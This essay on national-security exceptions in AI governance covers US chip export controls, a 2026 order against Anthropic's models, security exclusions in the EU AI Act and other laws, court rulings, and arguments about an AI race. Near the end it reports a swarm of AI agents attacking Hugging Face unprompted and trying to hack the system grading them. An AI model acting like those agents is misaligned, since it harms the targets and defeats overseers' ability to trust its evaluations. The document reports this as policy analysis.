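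In November 2026 the United States moved to restrict the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. It had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, so a Chinese company could lawfully use chips in Malaysia, for example, that it could not import. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies from certain countries. These are countries under American arms embargoes, including China, and the rule also covers their companies' foreign subsidiaries. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were commonly used to train AI models in 2023.

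The new rule fits the military supply clause poorly because it depends on where a customer's headquarters are and how much computing it buys, not on whether the customer has anything to do with an army. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's stated aim of undermining the ability of companies from these countries to use American chips "to train advanced SI models", where SI stands for "super intelligence". The United States could argue that any advanced Chinese model will reach the Chinese military sooner or later. That may be true, but it is close to Australia's argument about long-term plans, which the American delegate rejected in 1947. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the commerce secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers will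 pass them on.

In June, before the November rule, the United States moved to close other gaps in its chip controls. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said then that the United States had "repeatedly abused export controls in the name of national security" (Xinhua, *China says U.S. abuse of export controls disrupts global semiconductor industrial, supply*, 2026). After the November rule, China promised "necessary measures" (CNA, *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'*, 2026).

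China's own controls weaken its complaint. A 2020 law allows it to retaliate with export controls. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip rules, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals with both industrial and military uses. It added controls on rare earths in 2025 and relaxed some of them that November as part of the deal with the United States. Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies* reports that in October 2026 China announced that exporters would have to register 40 more products before shipping them, including some in AI. When a government imposes a ban in answer to another country's ban and lifts it when that country gives way, the ban is hard to explain as a judgement about which goods would help a foreign army. Article XXI contains no right of retaliation, even if China says it is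 only defending itself.

Other countries now adopt export controls partly because the United States asks them to. In a trade agreement signed in February 2026, the United States agreed to cut its additional tariff on Taiwanese goods from 20% to 15%, and Taiwanese companies pledged to invest at least $250 billion in connection with the deal. The agreement also contains provisions on "alignment" of export controls. Yee (2026), in *The U.S.-Taiwan ART’s Export Control Puzzle*, asks what alignment requires. This matters because Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, including some that reached the blacklisted Chinese company Huawei.

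Article XXI lets a state protect its own essential security interests, not those of a trading partner. Taiwan can easily claim a security interest in keeping advanced chips from China. A country that had no security dispute with China and copied the American list to get a lower tariff would have a much weaker claim, since its reason would be commercial. Agreements like this one could still make controls more effective, because a control that only one supplier applies mostly helps its competitors.

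### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

Chip controls limit what rivals can build, but in June 2026 the United States used the same kind of power to restrain an American AI developer. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the company shut the models off for all customers to avoid difficulties in complying. Access returned on 1 July.

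The government gave two reasons. It said the technology was essential to national security, and it disagreed with Anthropic about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, which adversaries might exploit. The second reason is an ordinary safety concern. Congress has passed no law that lets a regulator take a dangerous AI model off the market, but an export control took Fable 5 off the market at once, three days after its release. For anyone who thinks governments will need to stop a model quickly, this counts in favour of security powers.

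The directive restricted access by nationality, but a jailbreak works the same for everyone. Its terms would have let an American criminal keep using the models while cutting off a hospital in an allied country. American users lost access only because Anthropic found it too hard to separate its customers by nationality. If the aim was to stop people from exploiting a dangerous flaw, an order to fix the flaw or withdraw the model would have served it better.

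The extent of the government's power is also unclear. The Commerce Department had long held that a company exports nothing when foreigners use software on its American servers without downloading it. Most people use AI models this way. The November rule on data centres narrowed that view for computing power, but it came five months after the June order.

Outsiders had little way to judge the government's motives. Anthropic had already fallen out with the Defense Department over the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the government had designated the company a supply-chain risk. RUSI thinks the government was making an example of Anthropic. The government could answer that it was responding to a specific flaw in a new model. A published standard for how serious a flaw must be to justify such a directive would have helped settle this, but there was none,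 and the White House and Anthropic began working on one only after the directive. An executive order issued ten days before the directive had set up voluntary government previews of new models, but the threshold for which models it covers is classified.

The directive shut out foreigners, including many of the independent evaluators who test AI models and many of the security researchers who use the models to find weaknesses in their own systems. RUSI points out that evaluators will need more access to find flaws such as jailbreaks as models become more sophisticated. On the day of the June executive order, Anthropic announced that it was widening access to Mythos, partly to make amends with European organisations, but the government overrode that within two weeks. An AI agreement could require the United States to let foreign inspectors test its most capable models. An order worded like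 this one would keep all of those inspectors out, perhaps on the ground that a model was too dangerous for foreigners to see.

Allied governments learned that they could lose access to an American model overnight. RUSI expects this to strengthen European and British efforts to build their own models and to push poorer countries towards Chinese models that anyone can download. Neither the US government nor the developer can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so the order may have made the next dangerous flaw harder to contain.

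A government doesn't need a secret threshold to get access to a model. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Developers are wary of giving a regulator that much access, but they can read in advance what the office may ask for and on what grounds.

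## Security exclusions in AI laws and treaties

The AI Office's powers over developers don't extend to what armies and intelligence services do with AI. Article 2(3) of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems to the extent that anyone, whether a ministry or a private contractor, sells, installs or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It also excludes systems run abroad whose output is used in the EU only for those purposes, and it leaves member states' powers over national security unaffected.

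The Act does not define national security. Agencies do not have to apply for the exclusion or record that they are relying on it, so in practice whoever uses the system initially decides whether the exclusion applies. A national regulator could disagree, and the dispute could reach the EU's Court of Justice, but the regulator would first have to learn that the system existed.

The exclusion widened during the negotiations. The European Commission's original proposal, quoted in ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), excluded only AI "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". National governments wanted to exclude national security as well, and Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* dates the final wording to the last stage of their talks with the European Parliament.

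### A public model in an intelligence service

Suppose a European company sells a general-purpose language model to the public, and a domestic intelligence service buys access. Its analysts use the model to summarise intercepted messages and rank the senders by how dangerous they seem.

As the model's developer, the company must still document it and, if it is among the most capable models, test it for serious risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The company sells the model mainly to civilians, so the exclusion does not exempt it from these duties. Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that suppliers must comply with the Act if they sell a system for both security and ordinary purposes.

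The Act doesn't cover the service's own use. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, the exclusion covers use "with or without modification", so the service doesn't need to adapt the product first. If a police force ranked suspects this way, the Act would probably class the system as high-risk and require human oversight and records of its operation. These requirements don't apply to the intelligence service, and neither do the Act's outright bans, such as the one on building facial recognition databases by scraping the internet. The company still has a duty to report serious incidents, but the exclusion weakens that duty because a secret customer has little reason to tell the company about them.

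Suppose the service then lends its system to the police to look for burglars. Under Recital 24, a system used even temporarily for law enforcement falls under the Act, and whoever uses it that way must make sure it complies. The police would therefore be responsible for the compliance of a system that another agency set up in secret. If they return it and the service goes back to looking for spies, that use is excluded again.

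The exclusion matters most if the company builds a version with fewer safeguards and sells it only to the service. That version has no civilian purpose, so the company could argue that the law never covered it. This argument is open to some doubt because the exclusion mentions AI *systems*, while the testing duties apply to the underlying *model*. If the argument succeeds, the AI Office can examine the public version but not the one with fewer safeguards.

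National security is also hard to separate from ordinary policing. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as preventing a terrorist attack, and normally need approval from a judge or an independent authority. An intelligence service using the same cameras to find the same attackers needs no approval under the Act, though national law may require it. France's domestic intelligence service does both jobs, since it also carries out criminal investigations into terrorism. A Verfassungsblog post predicts that the difficulty of separating the two will limit the exclusion in practice. It could equally widen the exclusion, because the agency usually decides whether to call its work national security.

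### The Council of Europe convention and South Korea's act

The Council of Europe's AI convention excludes defence entirely and makes coverage of national security optional. Under Article 3, a state "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities related to protecting its national security interests, with the understanding that such activities will respect international law, including human rights, and democratic institutions.

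The phrase "related to" is loose, and the AI convention has no court that could narrow it the way the WTO's Appellate Body narrowed a similar phrase. If states disagree about the wording, they negotiate, possibly at a conference of all the parties. The Council of Europe (2024) published an explanatory report with the convention but says in it that the report is not an authoritative interpretation.

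People in the Council of Europe's 46 member states can still take a government to the European Court of Human Rights if a security service violates their rights. The United States, Canada and Japan have signed the AI convention, but the court has no power over them. The convention would add little on security for the EU. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025) sets out a proposal for the EU to conclude the convention and implement it exclusively through EU legislation. That legislation is chiefly the AI Act, which has its own security exclusion.

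South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. It exempts AI that is solely for national defence or national security, and a presidential decree specifies which tasks qualify. The government therefore decides what is exempt, but unlike the EU, it does so in advance and in a public document.

Security exclusions could have large consequences for safety. The *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, applies the act's safety duties to systems trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A system trained with that much computation but built only for the defence ministry would be exempt.

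APC and Jinbonet (2025), two digital rights groups, call the defence and security exemption in South Korea's AI act controversial. They also note that parliament passed the act in December 2024, amid the turmoil over President Yoon Suk-yeol's brief declaration of martial law. Yoon had justified martial law by citing a threat from "anti-state forces", and weeks later parliament left the scope of national security to be defined by presidential decree. A different president issued the decree, but any successor can amend it.

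### How exclusions differ from Article XXI

A state that relies on Article XXI has to defend its claim if another WTO member complains. A government can rely on the AI exclusions without an emergency, and does not have to notify anyone or justify its decision. The WTO has an incomplete tally of security restrictions, but there is no equivalent for the AI Act.

| Rule | What it covers | Who decides first | Who can review |
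|---|---|---|---|
| GATT Article XXI | Action in listed circumstances, such as war or trade in arms | The state that invokes it | A WTO panel, though the United States disagrees |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(3) | AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes | The supplier or the agency | National regulators and courts, and the EU's Court of Justice |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 3 | Defence always; national security if the state chooses | The state | No court under the convention |
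| South Korea's AI Basic Act | AI solely for defence or national security | The government, by decree | South Korean courts |

The AI exclusions are narrower than Article XXI in one respect. Because they use the words "exclusively" and "solely", a supplier that also sells to civilians is still subject to the law. Under Article XXI, by contrast, the United States can argue that it may block sales of a commercial chip because some will reach an army. A government also can't easily use the AI exclusions to protect an industry, as Sweden used security to protect its shoe industry, because a product such as a chatbot for banks remains subject to the law however much the country wants a strong AI sector.

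### The case for excluding security, and the case against

Governments say that international bodies lack the power to regulate security. This argument is strong for the Council of Europe, whose 1949 statute puts national defence outside its remit. It is weaker for the EU. The EU's founding treaty makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State", and Recital 24 relies on that, but the Commission, which guards its legal powers closely, proposed excluding only military AI. The argument does not apply to South Korea, which can regulate its own intelligence service. In its release, the South Korean ministry points out that the EU has a similar exclusion. If that exclusion influenced the drafters, South Korea copied a provision that the EU had justified by limits on its own powers.

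Secrecy is a better reason for a security exclusion. Regulators who enforce the AI Act can ask for technical documents and sometimes source code, and high-risk systems generally go into an EU database. A spy agency that filed this information would reveal to its targets what it can detect. But this is an argument for secret inspection by people with security clearance. Several European countries already let specialised bodies inspect their intelligence services.

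Governments also argue that the same limits would not bind their rivals. Russia left the Council of Europe in 2022 after invading Ukraine, so limits on military AI in the convention would have bound Ukraine and not Russia. This argument is strong for weapons but much weaker for domestic surveillance, because checking whether an algorithm wrongly flags citizens as terrorists gives a state's rivals no obvious advantage.

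Critics prefer the approach of the European Convention on Human Rights. *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), by CINGO, which represents international NGOs at the Council of Europe, starts from that convention. The convention has no general exclusion for national security. It lets a state limit some rights, such as privacy, if the limit is lawful and necessary in a democratic society, and a court can check whether it is. Those conditions still apply to a security service that uses AI, but they mainly help after someone has been harmed and found out about it. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* is more resigned and describes the exclusions as the usual ones, "necessary to satisfy multiple nations".

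Nobody has to disclose that they are relying on these exclusions, so critics mostly cite older kinds of surveillance. In 2021 journalists revealed that Pegasus, a spyware program, had targeted Hungarian reporters and lawyers. Hungary's data protection authority reported in January 2022 that each case had met the legal conditions, on grounds of national security. In a case closer to AI, France in 2015 allowed its intelligence services to run algorithms on telephone and internet traffic to find possible terrorists. Parliament made the power permanent in 2021 and extended it to foreign interference in 2024. Together, the cases show that national security can be used to justify surveillance of journalists and that surveillance powers can expand after lawmakers approve them. They do not show that the AI Act's exclusion has led to abuse.

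### Military AI

Recital 24 also says that public international law is a better framework than the AI Act for regulating AI in the use of lethal force. The laws of war require armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and many states must review new weapons before using them. But states have not agreed on any binding rules specifically for military AI.

The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced non-binding texts. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, supported a call to action at The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, a similar number, but not China, endorsed a more detailed blueprint that called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. At A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final text, and neither the United States nor China did.

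The United States launched a declaration on military AI and autonomy in 2023. By the end of 2024, more than 50 states had endorsed it, but China and Russia had not. Endorsing states say they will test military AI throughout its life and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. These are sensible standards, and a military that followed them would have fewer accidents. The first version also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version dropped this. The declaration needs no security exclusion, because each military judges for itself whether it is complying.

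Talks on a binding treaty have gone furthest on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. They take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations. At a conference that November, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed launching them. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), the conference instead agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the result to American and Russian opposition.

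Most countries supported work towards a treaty, but the Geneva talks decide by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. Blocking a treaty is more effective than any escape clause, since the state never makes a promise it might later have to explain away. The UN General Assembly could start talks by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. But no nuclear-armed state has joined that treaty, and the main developers of military AI might likewise stay out of a treaty on their weapons. A UN disarmament official called the Geneva outcome a "significant achievement". It kept Russia and the United States in the talks, but it also meant at least two more years without rules.

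### What the EU's highest court allows

Courts can sometimes review security measures even when a law on AI excludes them. On 6 October 2020 the EU's Court of Justice decided two sets of cases about communications data, which show who contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said.

Privacy International, a British campaign group, challenged Britain's practice of ordering telecom companies to hand over customers' data in bulk to its intelligence agencies. Britain argued that EU law didn't apply because national security was each state's sole responsibility. The EU's Court of Justice held that a state cannot escape EU law merely by citing national security. The EU's electronic privacy rules apply when a state orders a company to process or hand over data, and they did not allow Britain to demand everyone's data indiscriminately. If a state collects data itself, without placing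 duties on companies, only national law and human rights law apply, not the EU's electronic privacy rules.

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, brought one of the other cases, against France's rules on keeping communications data. The Court was less strict with governments in that case, ruling that a state may order companies to keep everyone's data if it faces a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable". The order must be limited in time, and a court or an independent body must be able to review it and make a binding decision.

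The Court set similar conditions for France's traffic-scanning algorithms. A state may use the algorithms only while it faces such a threat, and under independent review. Their criteria must be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory, and a human must check each match before the state acts against anyone. A legislator could write much the same conditions into an AI law, so the ruling undermines the claim that security algorithms are too sensitive for general rules.

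The practical effect in France was smaller. In 2021 its highest administrative court found the terrorist threat serious enough to let companies keep storing everyone's data, provided that the government regularly reassessed the threat. The government renewed the data retention order in later years. The review forced the government to state the threat and put a date on the measure, as a derogation does, but companies still kept most French people's data.

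The AI Act's drafters knew of these rulings. The 2020 judgments depended on whether the state or a company processed the data, and the Act's exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity". Similarly, in the history of self-judging clauses, some states responded to a court's power to review by adopting stronger wording. Verfassungsblog says that the exception contravenes earlier EU case law and that a future ruling could bring the Act back into line. "Contravenes" may be too strong, because the Court was interpreting a privacy law and legislators can give a new law a narrower scope. But the judgments make it hard to argue that the EU's treaties *required* such a broad exclusion. Under the Court's reasoning, privacy law would also still bind a company that processes data on a security agency's orders.

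National constitutions can also restrict such systems. In February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against laws in Hesse and Hamburg that let police analyse their stored data automatically. According to APC and Jinbonet, the laws set no limits on the data or the processing, and required only that the processing should help prevent crime. The court didn't need a law on AI to decide the case, though it concerned the police rather than intelligence agencies.

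### The split over Anthropic in the United States

American courts have reviewed a security claim directed at limits on military AI. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, and its terms banned using its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. On 3 March he determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days.

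Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two different laws (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). In August a federal judge in San Francisco held that one designation was unlawful and was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the view that continuing to use Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a security risk covered by a 2018 procurement law. It accepted the government's argument that the risk lay in Anthropic's ability to influence its own models.

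A military has good reason to worry about a supplier that might restrict a tool during an operation, but it could buy from another supplier instead. The designation also restricted what other contractors could use in their work for the Pentagon. Nearly every AI developer can change its models after selling them, so the majority's reasoning could apply to most of the industry. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, makes a related complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates uncertainty for contractors.

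On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive", and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, though Judge Karen Henderson's dissent should help Anthropic.

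The two rulings concern different laws, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but they show how much the outcome depends on the question judges ask. The San Francisco judge considered why the government had acted and found retaliation. The majority in Washington considered whether the record supported a risk of the kind the law describes and found that it did. WTO panels face a similar choice between looking for signs of another purpose and accepting any plausible link to security.

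Domestic courts have some advantages over WTO panels. Anthropic received two court decisions within seven months of the designation, much less time than a full WTO case takes. An American court can also order its own government to stop the challenged action.

Courts can review a government's security claim only if someone with a right to sue brings a case. Anthropic could sue because the government's security claim hurt its business. If a government instead used national security to excuse a developer from safety tests it had promised other countries, the developer would probably welcome the exemption, and the other countries would generally have no claim in that government's courts. Privacy International and La Quadrature du Net sued on behalf of the public, but they could rely on a right to privacy, which skipping a safety test does not violate.

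## How competitiveness arguments weaken AI pledges

A government that wants to weaken or abandon an AI pledge seldom needs to invoke a security exclusion or persuade a court to accept one. Most pledges aren't law, and governments can rewrite or postpone the ones that are. Since early 2025, governments have refused to sign pledges, agreed on texts that contain no commitments, delayed duties they had already adopted, and tried to override stricter rules set by lower levels of government.

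Competitiveness arguments accompanied all of these moves, but it is hard to tell how much difference they made. A government may talk about foreign rivals because that sounds better than its other reasons. The most useful evidence would be drafts showing which passages officials struck out and why. If those are unavailable, cases where a government changed its position while the competition stayed the same would also help.

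### Refusing to sign in Paris

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement in favour of inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. The statement was not binding, so signing would have done little to constrain them legally.

Vice President JD Vance told the 2025 Paris AI summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He did not discuss the text of the summit's statement, which the United States refused to sign. The United States had signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and a further statement in Seoul in 2024, when it was already restricting chip sales to China. The rivalry was much the same in 2025, but the new president distrusted international bodies and was removing language about inclusion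 from American policy at home. His views are at least as likely as competition with China to explain the refusal. The argument that competition was the reason would be stronger if drafts showed American officials objecting to passages that would have slowed American developers, but the published text contains hardly any such passages.

Britain gave nearly the opposite reason, that the statement did not go far enough. A government spokesperson said it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". Three days after the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits that explanation. But Britain was also hoping to avoid American tariffs and had just published a plan to attract AI investment. Critics suspected it of following Washington, which the prime minister's office denied.

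A year later Britain endorsed the declaration from the next summit, in New Delhi, which was no more specific than the Paris one. If vagueness had been Britain's main reason for not signing in Paris, it should have kept Britain from signing in New Delhi too. One difference was that the United States signed this time.

### Agreeing on less in New Delhi

The summit texts had been getting weaker. In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU said they would work on thresholds beyond which an AI model's risks would be severe, and they aimed to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The Paris statement set no thresholds. The New Delhi declaration of February 2026, endorsed by 86 countries including the United States and China, referred to voluntary initiatives and contained no concrete commitments that a state could break or would need to escape.

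India said it wanted to shift attention to access and development. Most of the countries present do not build advanced models, so they have good reason to care more about computing power and skills. That explains why India added those subjects, but not why the earlier work on risk thresholds had disappeared.

The number of governments partly explains the weak text, since 86 will agree on less than 27 would. American opposition probably explains more. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, told the summit that the administration would "totally reject global governance of AI", and any text his delegation could sign would not create much oversight. To show that competitiveness mattered, one would want evidence that a delegation had a promise to test or report removed from a draft because it would hold back its country's companies. If India never proposed such a promise, the choice of agenda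 mattered more.

In return, the organisers got a declaration backed by both AI powers. This is a better starting point for later talks than one the United States has rejected, provided that somebody adds commitments to it.

### Postponing the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, lending and policing. Those duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. EU legislators agreed on new start dates of 2 December 2027 for most of these systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

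The Commission's main reason for the delay was practical. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and some member states had not yet named regulators. The late standards made the delay easy to justify, but they don't explain its timing. Both problems already existed in July 2025, when the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause and the Commission said there would be none. In August President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. In September Mario Draghi, who had written the EU's main report on its weak competitiveness, also called for a pause. Within two months of Draghi's call, the Commission changed its mind.

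A delay meant to wait for standards should end when the standards are ready. The Commission originally proposed roughly that, with the later dates as a backstop. Legislators chose fixed dates, so companies can wait until December 2027 even if the standards are ready sooner. Fixed dates make planning easier, but they tie the delay less closely to its stated reason. A second postponement after the standards were finished would be much better evidence that competitiveness was the real concern.

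The AI Act's testing and reporting duties for the most capable general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and the EU did not postpone them. If it had been worried mainly about losing a race to build the best models, it would probably have delayed those duties. The companies that asked for a pause were mostly users of AI and makers of ordinary products, and they got relief from compliance costs.

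### Overriding the American states

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, so most of the binding AI laws that American developers face come from the states. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge those state laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the ones it found onerous. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with onerous laws. A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order worked mainly as pressure on the states while the administration asked Congress for a national law that would override theirs.

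Trump said the country needed a single national AI framework because companies could not cope with 50 sets of rules and because it was in a race with its adversaries. The first reason would hold even if China had no AI industry, and a strict national law would solve that problem as well as a lenient one. Since Trump asked for a "minimally burdensome" framework, uniformity can't have been his only aim.

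The AI race does not explain the order's targets well. The order singled out Colorado's law, which covers algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending and does little to slow the training of advanced models. Trump also told his officials to leave most state rules on data centres out of the national law, although blocking data centres holds back AI development far more directly than Colorado's law does. Industry lobbying and conservative objections to anti-discrimination rules explain these choices better. If the government went on to sue mainly over laws on training and testing advanced models, the race would look more like the real motive.

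In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, although supporters of the ban had argued that it would help the United States stay ahead of China. At least in that vote, the competitiveness argument did not persuade legislators to give up existing rules.

### The race argument

In each of these cases, officials could point to the more general claim that a country which restrains itself gives the lead to a rival which does not. McBride and Thierer (2025) argue for this claim in full in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*.

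Competitiveness arguments rest on the premises that countries controlling AI and its supply chains will gain large strategic advantages, and that the United States' lead is not secure because China is working to overtake it. On this view, any agreement that might limit American AI must be justified on security grounds, however well intended.

McBride and Thierer also doubt that states could agree on what to promise. People within a single country disagree about what a "safe" or "aligned" model is, and governments with opposed political values will disagree more. Even a clear promise would be hard to check. Inspectors could monitor nuclear weapons because the parts were rare, expensive and bulky. For AI, they would need deep access to the model, its data and its code, and McBride and Thierer think neither companies nor governments would allow it.

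That leaves trust, and they see no grounds for it. They write that states "cheat and fail to live up to their legal commitments" when their security or prosperity is at stake. Safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations", they argue, so if the United States accepted limits, its rivals would use the time to catch up or even pull ahead. The world would then get both its AI and its rules for AI from China. They therefore see American leadership as the best safety policy, and they oppose binding limits but not talks about safety.

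The competitiveness argument is strong because it applies even when no government is reckless. Two governments that both prefer a slower pace could still race if neither can see what the other is doing. A safety pledge might also do more harm than good if only the more careful side keeps it.

### Replies to the race argument

The strength of the competitiveness argument depends largely on how dangerous AI is. McBride and Thierer wrote in January 2025 that AI was unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats, and if the technology is fairly safe, the only serious danger is that the wrong country leads. Events since then have made it harder to believe that AI is fairly safe. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other targets without being told to, and tried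 to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet.

A swarm like that would also harm the country that built it. Winning a race is worth much less if the winner is just the first to lose control of its systems. Chinese officials have similar worries. White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, has warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party.

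A country that slows down AI development protects itself from its own accidents but remains exposed to its rival's. Shared danger is therefore a good reason to seek an agreement but a weaker reason to slow down alone. Someone who accepts that the danger is shared can still doubt that an agreement would hold.

Another reply is that the claim can cause the race it describes. If American leaders keep saying that they must win, Chinese leaders will conclude that the United States won't restrain itself and will speed up, which then confirms the American view. Something like this happened in the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful of long-range missiles. The United States still built a force of 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union spent the rest of the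 decade catching up. China has many reasons of its own to want advanced AI, so calmer language in Washington would not end the competition, but it might make offers of restraint from either side easier to believe.

The evidence since 2025 is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the same sort of access that employees have, which McBride and Thierer would hardly have expected. But those evaluators work by agreement with the companies, not for a foreign government. White also reports that Anthropic decided not to submit its Mythos 5.1 model for testing by Britain's AI Security Institute. If an American company won't submit a model to a close ally for testing, American companies are not likely to accept Chinese inspectors any time soon.

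Some AI pledges would slow a country's research much more than others. Reporting accidents or keeping a person in charge of nuclear weapons slows it very little, and the Paris statement would not have slowed it at all. The argument that restraint lets rivals pull ahead is strongest against limits on how fast models improve. When governments apply it to every pledge, they weaken ones that are much easier to keep.

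Some American policymakers accept that there should eventually be an agreement but want a bigger lead first. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, reports estimates that American labs are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and a view in Washington that the United States should extend this lead to as much as two years before negotiating. Tighter chip controls would extend the lead, and China might then prefer a deal now to a worse one later. It might also refuse to lock in second place and hold off on a deal until it had caught up. If the United States always wants a larger lead before negotiating and China always wants a smaller gap, there will be no time when both are ready to negotiate.

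Mahmood adds that no two unequal powers have ever agreed to limit a critical technology in a way that took away the leader's advantage or held back the other's development. That may be true of two-party deals, but in the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries agreed not to build nuclear weapons while five were allowed to keep theirs.

### The companies' call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made an unusual challenge to the race argument from within the AI industry. He called for AI companies to slow the rate at which they make models more capable, so that there would be enough time to make each model safe and for outsiders to confirm that it was. He did not ask them to stop training models.

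His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would admit independent evaluators to check that it kept its safety promises and report incidents. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also backed the proposal, though Hassabis thought parts of it needed more work.

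ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the international agreements Amodei had in mind, from easiest to hardest. States could ban a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. They could agree to test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body. The hardest would be a "speed limit" on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up "relatively little strategic advantage".

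Amodei hoped a slowdown would gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. But the American lead may be no more than a year, and a slowdown that China did not join could use up all of it. He proposed to keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China while seeking its cooperation, two aims that conflict.

The American government rejected the idea within a day. ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) quotes the president as saying that the United States led China and that he wanted to keep that lead, "because whoever wins AI wins". He said there could be guardrails but named none. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, turned the competitiveness argument into a security argument. He wanted some safety measures, but not at the cost of America's edge over China, "because that would be a national security threat".

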